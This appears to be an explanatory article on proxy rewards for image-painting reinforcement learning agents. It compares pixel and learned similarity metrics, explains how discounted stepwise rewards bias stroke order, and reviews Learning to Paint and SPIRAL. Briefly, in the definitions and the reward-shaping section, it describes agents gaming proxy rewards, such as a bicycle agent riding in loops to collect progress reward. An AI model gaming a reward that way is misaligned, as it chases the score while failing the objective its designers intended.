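# Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning: when pixel-level rewards and human-perceived features diverge

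## Rewards, image distances and what people see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In some applications, the reward measures how closely an image matches a target. Engineers have used such rewards to train programs to paint a photograph stroke by stroke, to move a robot arm until the camera view matches a goal picture, and to write code that reproduces a screenshot. These rewards are attractive because a computer can calculate them quickly and without human help. But the calculation compares pixels, while a person looking at the same two pictures sees faces, objects and outlines. The reward can therefore rise while the picture looks no better, or looks worse.

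The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard vocabulary. The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and selects an action. One step later it receives a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. For a painting agent, the state might be the canvas so far and the target photograph, and an action might be one brush stroke. An episode is one complete run, such as a game or a painting. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, now usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting that rule.

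The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers usually multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. A reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much at γ = 0.9 (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and about nine-tenths as much at γ = 0.99.

Suppose a parent who wants a tidy room pays a child a coin for every toy that is out of sight by supper. The quickest way to earn the coins is to push everything under the bed. The tidy room is the true objective, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The number of hidden toys is the proxy reward, the measurable score that stands in for the true objective. A mismatch between the two is called reward misspecification. Reward hacking, which theorists have also defined formally, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward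 while failing or harming the true objective. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess agent that earns reward for taking pieces. The agent might find a way to take them even at the cost of the game, so the designer should reward only winning. The rules of chess settle who won, but nobody has a formula for whether an image looks like the photograph to a person, so anyone who wants to reward likeness automatically has to pick a proxy.

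### Distances between pixels

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, say from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image as three such grids. The simplest way to compare two images is pixel by pixel. L1 distance adds up the absolute differences |xᵢ − yᵢ|. L2 distance adds up the squared differences (xᵢ − yᵢ)², sometimes with a square root at the end, which does not alter any ranking. Dividing the sum of squares by the number of pixels gives the mean squared error. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) says this measure is popular because it is easy to calculate, has a clear physical meaning and is mathematically convenient for optimisation, but that it matches perceived quality poorly.

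Take a row of pixels that alternate between black and white: 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Shift the row by one pixel and it becomes 1, 0, 1, 0. Every pixel now differs from the original by 1, so the mean squared error is 1, the largest value possible on this scale. Now compare the original with a row of uniform grey, 0.5 throughout. Every pixel differs by 0.5, and the mean squared error is 0.25. By L2, then, a row with no stripes at all is closer to the original than the right stripes one pixel out of place. L1 gives the same ranking, 0.5 against 1. Yet a one-pixel shift is the example that Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, give of a change too small for a person to notice. (Stripes this fine may blend into grey on a dense screen, but the sums are the same for stripes ten pixels wide that move by ten.)

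Pixel distances treat each pixel as independent of its neighbours, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Their example is blur, which is a large change to the eye but a small one in L2. The striped row shows why an agent might produce blur. If the agent can paint stripes but cannot control which pixel they start on, its error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5, while plain grey always has an error of 0.25.

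L2 can also give the same score to pictures that look very different. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, adjusting each alteration until the mean squared error was 210 (with brightness measured from 0 to 255). The contrast-stretched version still looked very good, but the versions with heavy JPEG compression or blur had permanently lost detail.

### Structural similarity, learned features and discriminators

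Wang and his co-authors proposed the structural similarity index, SSIM, as a remedy. It compares the two images through a small window, 11 pixels by 11, that slides across both. Within each window it makes three comparisons: of average brightness, of contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values), and of structure, which is the correlation between the two patterns once brightness and contrast are out of the way. Write m₁ and m₂ for the two means, s₁ and s₂ for the standard deviations, c for the covariance, and a and b for small constants that prevent division by zero. In the usual form the product of the three comparisons is

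SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + a)(2c + b) / ((m₁² + m₂² + a)(s₁² + s₂² + b)).

The SSIM score is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 only when the images are identical. On the boat pictures, which L2 distance did not distinguish, SSIM was 0.99 for a uniform change of brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for JPEG compression. This order is much closer to how distorted the pictures look.

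For the striped row, SSIM also scores uniform grey above the shifted stripes. The shifted stripes have the right brightness and contrast, but they are white wherever the original is black, so their correlation with the original is −1 and their score is close to −1, the lowest possible. Uniform grey has no contrast and no correlation with the original, so it scores close to 0. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that SSIM was not designed for cases where geometric distortion matters much.

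Their alternative compares learned features. A neural network that has learned to classify photographs converts an image into successive layers of numbers, its activations, which respond to edges and colours in the early layers and to larger patterns further on. The Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, LPIPS, passes both images through the same network. At each position in each layer it scales the list of activations to length 1, takes the difference between the two images' lists, multiplies each entry by a weight, and adds up the squares. It then averages over positions and sums over layers:

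d = Σ (over layers) 1/(HW) · Σ (over positions) ‖w ⊙ (y − y₀)‖²

Here H and W are the height and width of the layer, y and y₀ are the scaled activations, w holds the weights, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The simplest version leaves the network unchanged and fits only the weights in w to human judgements. For VGG, a widely used network, there are 1,472 of these weights.

DreamSim, a metric by Fu and colleagues, compares whole images, whereas LPIPS compares small patches. It joins the outputs of three large networks: CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned to pair pictures with their captions, and DINO, which learned from pictures without labels. Each image becomes one long list of numbers, and the distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Fu and colleagues then adjusted about 0.67% of each network's parameters so that, of two candidate images,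 the one people had judged closer to a reference would also be closer by the metric, with a margin of 0.05.

A discriminator is a network that learns how to score images instead of using a fixed formula. It trains alongside the agent on a mixture of the agent's images and real or target ones, and learns to give high scores to the real or target images and low scores to the agent's. The score can then serve as the reward. As the agent improves, the discriminator trains on its newer attempts, so the standard for a high reward keeps changing. Nobody has to specify which differences matter, but the discriminator may come to rely on any regularity that separates the two sets, including one that no person would notice. Unless it receives the target photograph together with the agent's attempt, its score reflects only whether the attempt resembles real images in general.

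### How often the metrics agree with people

In the standard test of a metric, people see a reference image and two altered versions and choose the version closer to the reference. The metric's choice is the version with the smaller distance, and choosing at random would agree with people half the time. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements, most of them of this kind, on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Five people judged each test case, and a metric's score was the share of them who agreed with its choice, so choosing the left patch scored 80% if four of the five had chosen it.

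People disagree among themselves, so 100% is out of reach. If a share p of people choose one version, one more person drawn at random can expect a score of p² + (1 − p)², or 68% in the four-to-one case. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes this as the probability that two randomly chosen subjects agree. It is the usual human benchmark, though not a strict ceiling, since a metric that always sided with the majority would beat it. These are the percentages that Zhang and his co-authors report:

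| | Standard distortions (noise, blur, shifts, compression) | Distortions produced by neural networks | Output of real image-processing programs | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| L2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Features of AlexNet (an image classifier), equal weights | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet with fitted weights) | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |

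Despite its advantage on the boat, SSIM does no better than L2 here. The pixel-based measures fall furthest behind people on the standard distortions, which include shifts and warps. LPIPS was trained on the same types of distortion as those in the first two columns, so the third column is the fairer comparison. There, LPIPS closes a little over half the gap between L2 and people. Training on human judgements adds only 0.3 points to the plain AlexNet features. Most of the gain comes from what the network had already learned, since the same kind of network with random weights scored only 64.3% over all tests.

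A stronger vision network is not automatically a better reward. Zhang and his co-authors concluded that features which are better for classifying images are also better models of perceived similarity. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* reports that Kumar and colleagues found in 2022 that the correlation can turn negative, with more accurate classifiers making worse perceptual metrics.

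DreamSim's published figure is much higher, at 96.16%, but it comes from a different kind of test. Fu and colleagues generated 100,000 triplets of images that varied in pose, viewpoint, colour, number of items and shape. After ten rounds of judging, they kept only the triplets on which people all agreed, about 20,000. The figure therefore doesn't measure how DreamSim handles pictures that divide people, and it is not comparable with LPIPS's 70%. It is fairer to compare DreamSim with other models on the same triplets, where DINO alone agreed with people about 90% of the time and the three networks combined reached 90.8% before any tuning.

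People hold several senses of similarity at once, so a metric has no single human judgement to match. Zhang and colleagues show this by asking whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. Tuning a metric towards one sense can make it worse at another. DreamSim's tuning, for example, raised its agreement with people on the small-patch tests but lowered it on a set of images where the question was which objects belong together.

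### Fooling a metric

All these rates are for images that were made without the metric in mind. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested images altered to mislead the metric. For triplets from DreamSim's test set, they searched for the change to the reference image that most damaged the metric's choice, altering no pixel by more than 4/255 of the brightness range. DINO's agreement with people fell from 90.2% to 1.1%, and that of one version of CLIP fell from 85.1% to 0.0%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the attack turned nearly every correct answer into a wrong one.

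The same study also retrained CLIP to withstand such attacks, by penalising the network when a small perturbation moved its output away from the original network's output for the clean image. The hardened version agreed with people 91.1% of the time on untouched images, better than the original, and 71.8% under attack. Further tuning on human judgements brought it close to DreamSim. The improvement depends on the test, though. On Zhang's small patches, the hardened version's agreement fell from 74.1% to 20.3% under attack, still far below chance.

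An agent in training, like an attacker, searches for whatever the metric rates highly. Suppose a metric badly overrates one image in a thousand. A trial on ten images will expose the fault about 1% of the time, but an agent that tries ten thousand images will almost certainly find it. Because training reinforces whatever earned the most reward, finding one such image may be enough to teach the agent to exploit the fault. A high average agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a metric will make a good reward. That depends on how the metric behaves on the images that score highest, which may be unlike anything in the test set.

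Researchers can search for images that score highly on a similarity metric and look at the results. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels step by step to maximise its CLIP similarity to a chosen photograph. This produced noise, but the same procedure with hardened CLIP produced a recognisable reconstruction. Fu and colleagues ran a similar search and found that using DreamSim recovered the target's colours and shapes better than using DINO or OpenCLIP. DreamSim also performed better when they used each metric to steer a diffusion model, a program that generates realistic images, towards the target.

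A feature-based metric can assign distance zero to two different images, so an agent may earn the maximum reward without making a copy. Pixel distances avoid this problem because L2 is zero only when the two images are identical, and SSIM likewise gives a perfect score only to an identical image. They go wrong when ranking imperfect copies, which are all that an agent with a limited number of strokes can make. Holding the mean squared error at 2,500, Wang and colleagues searched for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM, and reached scores of 0.93 and −0.54. The highest-scoring image kept the local structure of the photograph and the lowest-scoring one reversed its contrast in places, though both had the same L2 distance from the photograph.

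An actual agent might not get as far with such tricks as the attack figures suggest. Croce and colleagues computed exactly how each pixel affected the metric and could alter every pixel separately. Many reinforcement learning agents receive only the score, and an agent that works with brush strokes or a robot arm cannot produce arbitrary noise. These limits probably give a weak metric some protection. However, an image distance depends only on the picture, not on the order in which its parts appeared, and the limits do not change that. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends using reward to specify what an agent should achieve, not how. An image distance on the finished canvas does this, so it gives identical paintings the same score even if one grew from a sketch and the other from scattered patches.

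## Learning to Paint: a reward that scores the picture and not the order of strokes

In *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Heng and Zhou (2019) trained a widely used agent to reproduce a photograph as a sequence of brush strokes on a digital canvas. They used no recordings of human painters and rewarded the agent only for bringing the canvas closer to the target photograph. Later researchers, who took it as the baseline for their own painting agents, praised its finished pictures but found that it painted them in an order quite unlike a person's.

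### How the agent chooses its strokes

At each step the agent receives the canvas so far, the target photograph and the step number, which indicates how many steps remain. Both pictures measure 128 by 128 pixels. Its action is a list of 13 numbers for each stroke. Six of them are the coordinates of three points, P₀, P₁ and P₂, which define a quadratic Bézier curve:

B(u) = (1 − u)²P₀ + 2(1 − u)uP₁ + u²P₂, with u running from 0 to 1.

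The curve starts at P₀, bends towards P₁ and ends at P₂. Four more numbers set the thickness and transparency at the two ends, so a stroke can taper or fade. The last three give its colour as amounts of red, green and blue.

Ordinary drawing software can turn these numbers into a stroke, but it doesn't show how the picture would change if one number were slightly different. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, which they call a neural renderer, to draw the same strokes as a graphics program when given the same numbers. They used randomly generated strokes, and training took 5 to 15 hours for each type of stroke. Because the network is differentiable, the training procedure can work backwards from the score to calculate whether to raise or lower each of the stroke's 13 numbers. This gives the agent much more information than the score alone, so it can search more efficiently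 for whatever the reward favours.

Two further networks, the actor and the critic, choose and evaluate the strokes. The actor is the policy, which takes in the state and outputs the stroke parameters. The critic estimates V, the discounted sum of future rewards from a given state. It learns to make V(sₜ) close to rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), where sₜ is the state at step t, rₜ is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor. The actor learns to choose strokes that maximize the immediate reward plus the critic's estimate for the resulting canvas.

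Learning to Paint uses a version of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions. In the original DDPG, the critic also has to learn how a stroke changes the canvas. Here the renderer computes that change, so the critic doesn't have to learn it. On photographs of faces, the L2 distance between the finished paintings and their targets was 20 times smaller than with the original DDPG.

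The agent chooses five strokes each time it receives the canvas, so a 200-stroke painting is an episode of 40 steps. Huang and colleagues call each group of strokes an action bundle, and found that bundles of five worked best. They suggest that the agent plans ahead more easily when it has fewer decisions to make, although each decision is harder.

### The reward and the results

After each bundle the agent receives the reward

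rₜ = Lₜ − Lₜ₊₁,

where Lₜ is the loss, a measure of how far the canvas at step t is from the target. A bundle that brings the canvas closer earns a positive reward, and one that spoils it earns a negative reward. An earlier painting agent, SPIRAL, received a reward only when its painting was finished. Huang and colleagues argue that such rewards become too sparse as the number of strokes grows. For L they used the score of a discriminator that examines the canvas and the target as a pair, and they trained another version of the agent with L2 distance for comparison.

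They trained separate agents on four collections of images, with more strokes for the more complicated pictures:

| Collection | What the images show | Strokes per painting | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 5 | 2 hours |
| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street | 40 | 20 hours |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 200 | about 40 hours |
| ImageNet | Scenes and objects in 1,000 categories | 400 | about 40 hours |

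Huang and colleagues describe the digits and house numbers as perfect reproductions. The faces were close to their targets but lost some detail, and the ImageNet paintings kept the outlines and colours of objects but lost some texture. They varied the number of strokes for faces from 100 to 1,000, and the error fell as the number rose.

In the comparison of the two rewards, also on faces, the agent trained on the discriminator's score produced richer textures and, surprisingly, a lower L2 distance on test images than the agent trained to reduce L2 distance. This result does not fully support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the discriminator measures the difference between a painting and a photograph better than L2 does. Since another agent with the same brush and number of strokes achieved a lower L2 distance, the L2 agent must not have found the lowest-L2 paintings it could make. This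 suggests that the discriminator's score was easier to learn from, but does not show that it ranks pictures the way people do. The claim about textures is based on sample paintings rather than viewers' ratings.

### Why the order drops out

Suppose the painting takes T steps and there is no discounting, so γ = 1. The return is

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_{T−1} − L_T) = L₀ − L_T.

Every intermediate loss appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these losses cancel (a telescoping sum). Only L₀, the loss of the blank canvas, and L_T, the loss of the finished painting, remain. The agent cannot change L₀, so two stroke sequences that end in the same picture earn the same return.

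The argument holds for any loss L that depends only on the canvas and the target, whether L is L1, L2, SSIM, LPIPS or a discriminator. A discriminator changes during training, so the cancellation is exact only when a single version of it scores the whole episode. A better metric can change which finished pictures earn the most reward, but at γ = 1 it cannot make the agent prefer one sequence of strokes over another that produces the same picture.

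The same cancellation appears in the theory of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to a task so that the agent learns faster. Careless shaping can change what the agent learns to do. In a well-known case, an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward, and they identified a form that avoids them. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* write it as

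F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. Adding F to the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that an added reward of any other form may change it, unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to Müller and Kudenko (2025), potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies by return as well.

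In the painting version of this, the only reward in the original task is −L_T, given after the last stroke. Each canvas has a potential of −L, and the potential is zero once the episode ends. At γ = 1, the shaping reward for every step before the last is Lₜ − Lₜ₊₁. At the last step it is L_{T−1}, which added to the final −L_T gives L_{T−1} − L_T. These are exactly the rewards Huang and colleagues used. Their stepwise reward gives the agent more frequent feedback on the same task, which is to finish with a picture close to the target. Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*, used the same stepwise reward at about the same time and pointed out the connection with shaping.

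### What discounting changes

Painting agents often train with γ below 1, and then the intermediate losses no longer cancel. In the sum

(L₀ − L₁) + γ(L₁ − L₂) + γ²(L₂ − L₃) + …

the loss L₁ appears once as −L₁ and once as +γL₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)L₁. In the same way L₂ leaves −γ(1 − γ)L₂, and so on up to the last canvas. The return is therefore

L₀ − γ^(T−1) L_T − (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Lₜ, with the sum running from t = 1 to T − 1.

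The coefficients of L₁ to L_T add to 1, so the return equals the loss of the blank canvas minus a weighted average of the losses of all the later canvases. Earlier unfinished canvases have larger weights than later ones. The finished canvas has weight γ^(T−1), which shrinks as the episode gets longer. An agent can now earn more by reducing the loss sooner, even if the final picture stays the same.

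The safe form of shaping would be Lₜ − γLₜ₊₁. The actual reward is smaller by (1 − γ)Lₜ₊₁, which acts as a small penalty at every step for the error still on the canvas. Mellor and colleagues mention the missing γ in a footnote, and say that the reward makes the agent greedier when γ is below 1.

A small constructed example shows which orders benefit. Take a grey picture of 100 pixels, which an agent paints on a white canvas with three strokes that do not overlap. Each stroke fills its region perfectly:

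- The sky covers 70 pixels, each off by 0.3 before the stroke, so its squared error is 70 × 0.3² = 6.3.
- The coat covers 26 pixels, each off by 0.6, which makes 9.36.
- The eyes cover 4 pixels, each off by 0.9, which makes 3.24.

The blank canvas has a total error of 18.9 and the finished painting has none. These are the returns for the six possible orders:

| Order | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
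| Coat, sky, eyes | 18.9 | 17.65 |
| Coat, eyes, sky | 18.9 | 17.38 |
| Sky, coat, eyes | 18.9 | 17.35 |
| Sky, eyes, coat | 18.9 | 16.80 |
| Eyes, coat, sky | 18.9 | 16.77 |
| Eyes, sky, coat | 18.9 | 16.49 |

At γ = 0.9, the best order for any set of strokes that do not overlap runs from the stroke that removes the most error to the one that removes the least. Suppose two neighbouring strokes remove errors a and b. Putting a first earns a + γb, and putting b first earns b + γa, apart from a common factor. The difference is (1 − γ)(a − b), so the agent always earns more by first painting the stroke that removes the larger error.

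The eyes have the largest error per pixel on the blank canvas, but they cover so little of it that they come last in the painting order. A viewer would probably recognise a person once the coat and eyes were painted, but might not with only the coat and sky. Yet the agent receives 0.27 less reward if it paints the eyes second rather than last.

The order also depends on the distance measure and the canvas's starting colour, which have nothing to do with the subject. With L1 distance, the errors are 21 for the sky, 15.6 for the coat and 3.6 for the eyes, so the sky comes first. If the canvas starts black, the pale sky is off by 0.7, the coat by 0.4 and the dark eyes by 0.1. The squared errors are then 34.3, 4.16 and 0.04, and the sky again comes first. Huang and colleagues' agent starts on black, whereas Schaldenbrand and Oh (2020), in *Content Masked Loss*, started theirs on white and remarked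 that this biases it towards dark colours, which earn more reward on a white canvas.

Real strokes overlap, so their order can affect the finished picture. An opaque stroke of sky painted after the eyes may cover them. Order also changes how transparent strokes mix. On a white canvas, half-transparent black followed by half-transparent white gives a brightness of 0.75, and the reverse order gives 0.5. So even at γ = 1, some orders earn less reward because they lead to worse pictures. The agent may therefore learn, for example, to paint a background before the object in front of it. But many orders still lead to equally good pictures, and among those an undiscounted reward does not favour the one a person would choose.

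### How short-sighted the agent is

Huang and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, for each bundle of five strokes. At this rate a reward loses half its weight in under three bundles. In the weighted average of losses, the canvases after each of the first five bundles together have 72% of the weight, although they show at most the first 25 of 200 strokes. The finished painting has about 1/22,000 of the weight.

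That figure doesn't mean the agent neglects the final picture. When it reaches the last few bundles, the only way left to earn reward is to remove the remaining error. What the discount does is make early strokes depend almost entirely on their early effect. A bundle that increased the loss by 1 in order to prepare for a better result fifty strokes later would have to reduce the loss by about 13 at that point to be worthwhile. (The printed formula for the actor's objective has no γ before the critic's estimate. Taken literally, it gives the next bundle the same weight as the present one, and the weights decline at the same rate from there.)

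Huang and colleagues wanted the agent to maximise its total reward over the whole painting rather than the gain from the current stroke, and they describe the result as long-term planning. But their discount factor gives the agent little reason to plan more than a few bundles ahead.

Raising γ to 1 would remove the bias towards large errors, but it can make learning harder. Mellor and colleagues used γ = 1 for short paintings. For long ones, with up to 1,000 steps, values from 0 to 0.99 gave good results, even though at γ = 0 only the immediate gain from each stroke counts. Agents that received a reward only at the end did much worse. In one episode of 199 steps, such an agent used the first 156 for bright strokes that it later painted over, and drew a rough face with the remaining 43. The stepwise, discounted reward solved a training problem, and its bias towards certain stroke orders was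 a side effect.

Discounting does give the agent a reason to have a presentable canvas early on, much as painters want. Schaldenbrand and Oh compare painting to an anytime algorithm, which gives a usable result whenever someone interrupts it and a better one the longer it runs. They have in mind blocking in, where the painter makes the subject recognisable early and refines it afterwards. But a discounted reward scores the unfinished canvases by the same metric as the finished one, so a metric that gives the eyes little weight in the final picture also gives them little weight in the earlier ones.

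### The order in practice

Huang and colleagues say that their agent tends to work from coarse to fine, roughly as one would expect from an agent that removes large errors first. This sounds like blocking in, but Schaldenbrand and Oh disagree that the result resembles human painting. They write that it is often unclear what such agents are painting until the last strokes, and they found this problem with both L2 rewards and adversarial rewards, which come from a discriminator. Large patches of roughly the right colour can remove much of the error without making the subject recognisable.

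Singh and Zheng (2020), in *Combining Semantic Guidance and Deep Reinforcement Learning For Generating Human Level Paintings*, compared the painting sequences of Huang and colleagues' agent with those of their own, which has separate rewards for the main object and the background. They chose photographs of cars for which the two agents' final canvases were about equally far from the target in L2 distance. Huang and colleagues' agent painted conspicuous parts, such as windows, dark areas near the ground and a red tail-light, before the shape of the car had emerged. The other agent started with a rough outline of the car and added the tail-light later. These selected examples show that very different painting sequences can end at about the same L2 distance, but they cannot establish how often the two agents differ in this way.

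The odd order of strokes persisted when the reward changed from L2 pixel distance to a discriminator's score. Huang and colleagues' main agent maximised a discriminator's score, which was also the reward for the baseline in Singh and Zheng's car paintings. Some later descriptions of painting agents nevertheless suggest that pixel distance was the cause. In *Intelli-Paint*, Singh, Smith and colleagues (2021) write that previous works "directly minimize the pixel wise distance" between the canvas and the target. Of Huang and colleagues' agents, this is true only of the L2 version they trained as a comparison.

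The choice of metric still matters when γ is below 1, because it determines which errors count as large. A tail-light covers few pixels, so it would add little to an L2 loss unless its colour were very different from the canvas. Its early appearance suggests that the discriminator gave it more weight, though nobody appears to have measured this. In long paintings of faces, Mellor and colleagues' agents painted the eyes, nose and mouth in the earliest steps. Mellor and colleagues attribute this to the discount, which encourages believable intermediate canvases. Their discriminator was trained on photographs of faces, so it probably gave those features a lot of weight. Under that reward, the greedy order happened to suit human viewers better.

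### Painting in a grid

The user can improve the final picture at test time, without changing the reward, by dividing the target into a grid and having the agent paint each block as if it were a whole picture. The example command in Huang and colleagues' released code sets this option to 4, presumably for a four-by-four grid. According to Singh and Zheng, the agent's results on ImageNet became competitive only when the target was divided into 16 or 256 blocks.

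Schaldenbrand and Oh tested how much the grid helps. They had built a restricted version of the agent whose strokes a robot could paint. Its strokes were opaque, limited in length and fixed at 5% of the canvas in width, which was too thick to show eyes or mouths. They then had both the original and the restricted agent paint 125 strokes on the whole canvas, followed by 125 in each of 25 blocks, for a total of 3,250. With the grid, the restricted agent's final loss was similar to the original's. Part of the benefit comes from finer strokes, since dividing the canvas into quarters is equivalent to halving the brush width. The rest comes from having many more strokes.

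The grid also makes the painting more mechanical. The agent paints all the blocks in parallel, so empty sky develops at the same time as half a face, and the borders between blocks can cut through an object. Singh and Zheng object that this abandons the aim of imitating a human painter, increases the effective number of strokes, and moves the method towards copying pixels at the expense of the painterly look.

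Singh, Smith and colleagues make a similar complaint about several later painting programs, including some that do not use reinforcement learning. They want painting agents to assist human artists, and they argue that people cannot easily follow a sequence of strokes that jumps between finer and finer grids. The final loss does not measure how easy the sequence is to follow, so a developer who compared programs by that loss alone would keep the grid.

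## SPIRAL: replacing pixel distance with a trained discriminator

A year before *Learning to Paint*, researchers at DeepMind trained a painting agent on a discriminator's score instead of pixel distance. Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) described the agent, SPIRAL, in *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning*. They wanted it to work out the commands behind an image, such as the pen strokes in a handwritten letter or the list of objects in a 3D scene, without recordings of people drawing. Eslami, Kulkarni and Vinyals (2018) explained to general readers in *Learning to write programs that generate images* that the agent's reward signal "is itself learned". An improved version, SPIRAL++, later drew simple faces that look surprisingly human, although it was trained only on photographs.

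### From commands to a score

At each of 20 steps, SPIRAL receives the current canvas and issues a command with eight parts. Two set the end of the stroke and a control point that bends it. Five set the brush's pressure, its size, and the amounts of red, green and blue. The last determines whether the brush paints or only moves. Each stroke begins where the previous one ended.

A paint program then executes the command. Unlike the neural renderer in Learning to Paint, this program gives no information about how a slightly different stroke would have changed the picture, so the agent has to learn by trial and error. Training makes the commands in an episode more likely if the episode earns more reward than expected, and less likely if it earns less.

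The discriminator, D, scores the finished picture. Its training minimises

−(average score of real images) + (average score of the agent's images) + R.

The first two terms push the scores of real and painted images apart. The penalty R limits how sharply the score can change between similar images. The agent's reward is D's score for the finished picture at the last step and 0 at every earlier step.

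Without a target image, SPIRAL learns to make images that could belong to the training collection. When it has to copy a particular image, both the agent and the discriminator receive that target. The discriminator then scores pairs of images. A real pair contains the target twice, and a fake pair contains the target and the agent's attempt.

### Less pixel error without a pixel reward

Ganin and colleagues also trained agents to reduce the L2 distance to the target directly, and compared the two kinds of agent by L2 distance. The agents trained on the discriminator's score had the lower error on all four collections of images:

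| Collection | Agent trained on L2 | Agent trained on the discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Learned more slowly and ended with a higher error; failed without auxiliary rewards | Accurate copies |
| Omniglot (characters from 50 alphabets) | Failed to learn | Convincing copies |
| CelebA (faces of celebrities) | Improved a little on random strokes, then got stuck | Blurry faces with the right overall structure |
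| MuJoCo Scenes (up to five simple 3D objects) | Failed to solve the task | Nearly perfect copies |

As in the later comparison by Huang and colleagues, the L2 agents could have made pictures with a lower L2 distance, but their search failed to find them. In the 3D scenes, each command has about 590,000 possible settings, which gives roughly 10¹¹⁵ possible sequences of 20 commands. A general-purpose random search also failed on these scenes after thousands of attempts per image.

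The discriminator did not fully solve the search problem. When Huang and colleagues limited their agent to 20 opaque strokes per face, the same limit SPIRAL had, its L2 distance was a third of SPIRAL's. They attribute the gap partly to their differentiable renderer and partly to SPIRAL receiving a reward only at the end.

These comparisons are also sensitive to the training settings. The Japanese laboratory Dwango Media Village rebuilt SPIRAL in 2019, and the laboratory's *Reimplementation of the Reinforcement Learning System SPIRAL* reports that the results often varied greatly with the settings. Training on one collection of Japanese characters took more than 20 days, which left little time to try other settings. An L2 agent that fails outright might therefore succeed with different ones. Later L2 agents, including Huang and colleagues' own, did learn to copy faces when they received a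 reward at every step.

### Why L2 can be optimal and still teach badly

In an appendix, Ganin and colleagues show that L2 distance is itself an optimal discriminator for copying a single target. Suppose that R keeps the score from changing by more than one unit for each unit of L2 distance between two images. The gap between the target's score and that of the agent's image x is then at most the L2 distance between them. The score

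D(x) = −‖x − target‖

reaches this maximum for every possible x, so no discriminator can separate the target from the agent's images any better. (The appendix prints the distance without the minus sign, which the score needs if the target is to rank highest.) This would seem to make training a discriminator pointless.

However, L2 is not the only optimal discriminator. If the agent always makes the same image, a score that rises steadily along the straight line from that image to the target, and ignores all other differences, separates the two images just as well. Ganin and colleagues point out that many images close to the agent's attempt are equally far from the target. L2 gives them the same score, even if some look more like the target. The alternative score distinguishes between some of them and could guide the search.

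This part of the argument is weak. Moving the agent's image sideways by a tenth of its distance from the target, while keeping the L2 distance the same, changes the alternative score by only about half a per cent. The change is the same in every sideways direction, so images that look more like the target do not score better.

A more convincing explanation is that real discriminators are neural networks that never reach the theoretical optimum, and their scores can guide an agent better than L2 distance does. Ganin and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of a single solid circle in different positions, one of which is the target. The L2 distance is the same wherever the circle is, as long as it doesn't overlap the target circle, so it gives an agent no information about which way to move. They also trained a network to tell whether two of the pictures matched. Its score also singled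 out the target position, but it varied more smoothly with the circle's position.

L2 can even discourage an agent from drawing at all. When an agent copies a black digit onto a white canvas, a black stroke corrects the pixels that fall on the digit and adds error at the ones that fall outside it. The stroke lowers the total error only if more than half of it lands on the digit, and most random strokes don't. Similarly, a perfect circle that misses the target circle entirely has twice the squared error of an empty canvas.

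This may be why the L2 agents needed auxiliary rewards on handwritten digits. One that Ganin and colleagues describe is a penalty for leaving no visible strokes. But a discriminator does not rule out blank canvases either. Dwango Media Village trained an agent on a discriminator's score, found that it sometimes finished without drawing anything, and added a similar penalty.

### Rewarding the way a digit is drawn

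Ganin and colleagues also gave the digit-drawing agent a small negative reward each time it started a new continuous sequence of strokes, to encourage it to draw a digit in one movement, as a person usually does. This is an early example of rewarding how an agent draws. The discriminator could not have provided this reward, because a digit drawn in one movement can look identical to one drawn in five pieces.

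Mellor and colleagues used similar penalties when they trained SPIRAL++ to copy Omniglot characters. One applied to each new stroke and the other to the length of the stroke. Without them, the agents copied the characters almost perfectly but with "un-natural movements". The researchers adjusted the penalties by trial and error while looking at the results, so they relied on their own judgement of what looked natural.

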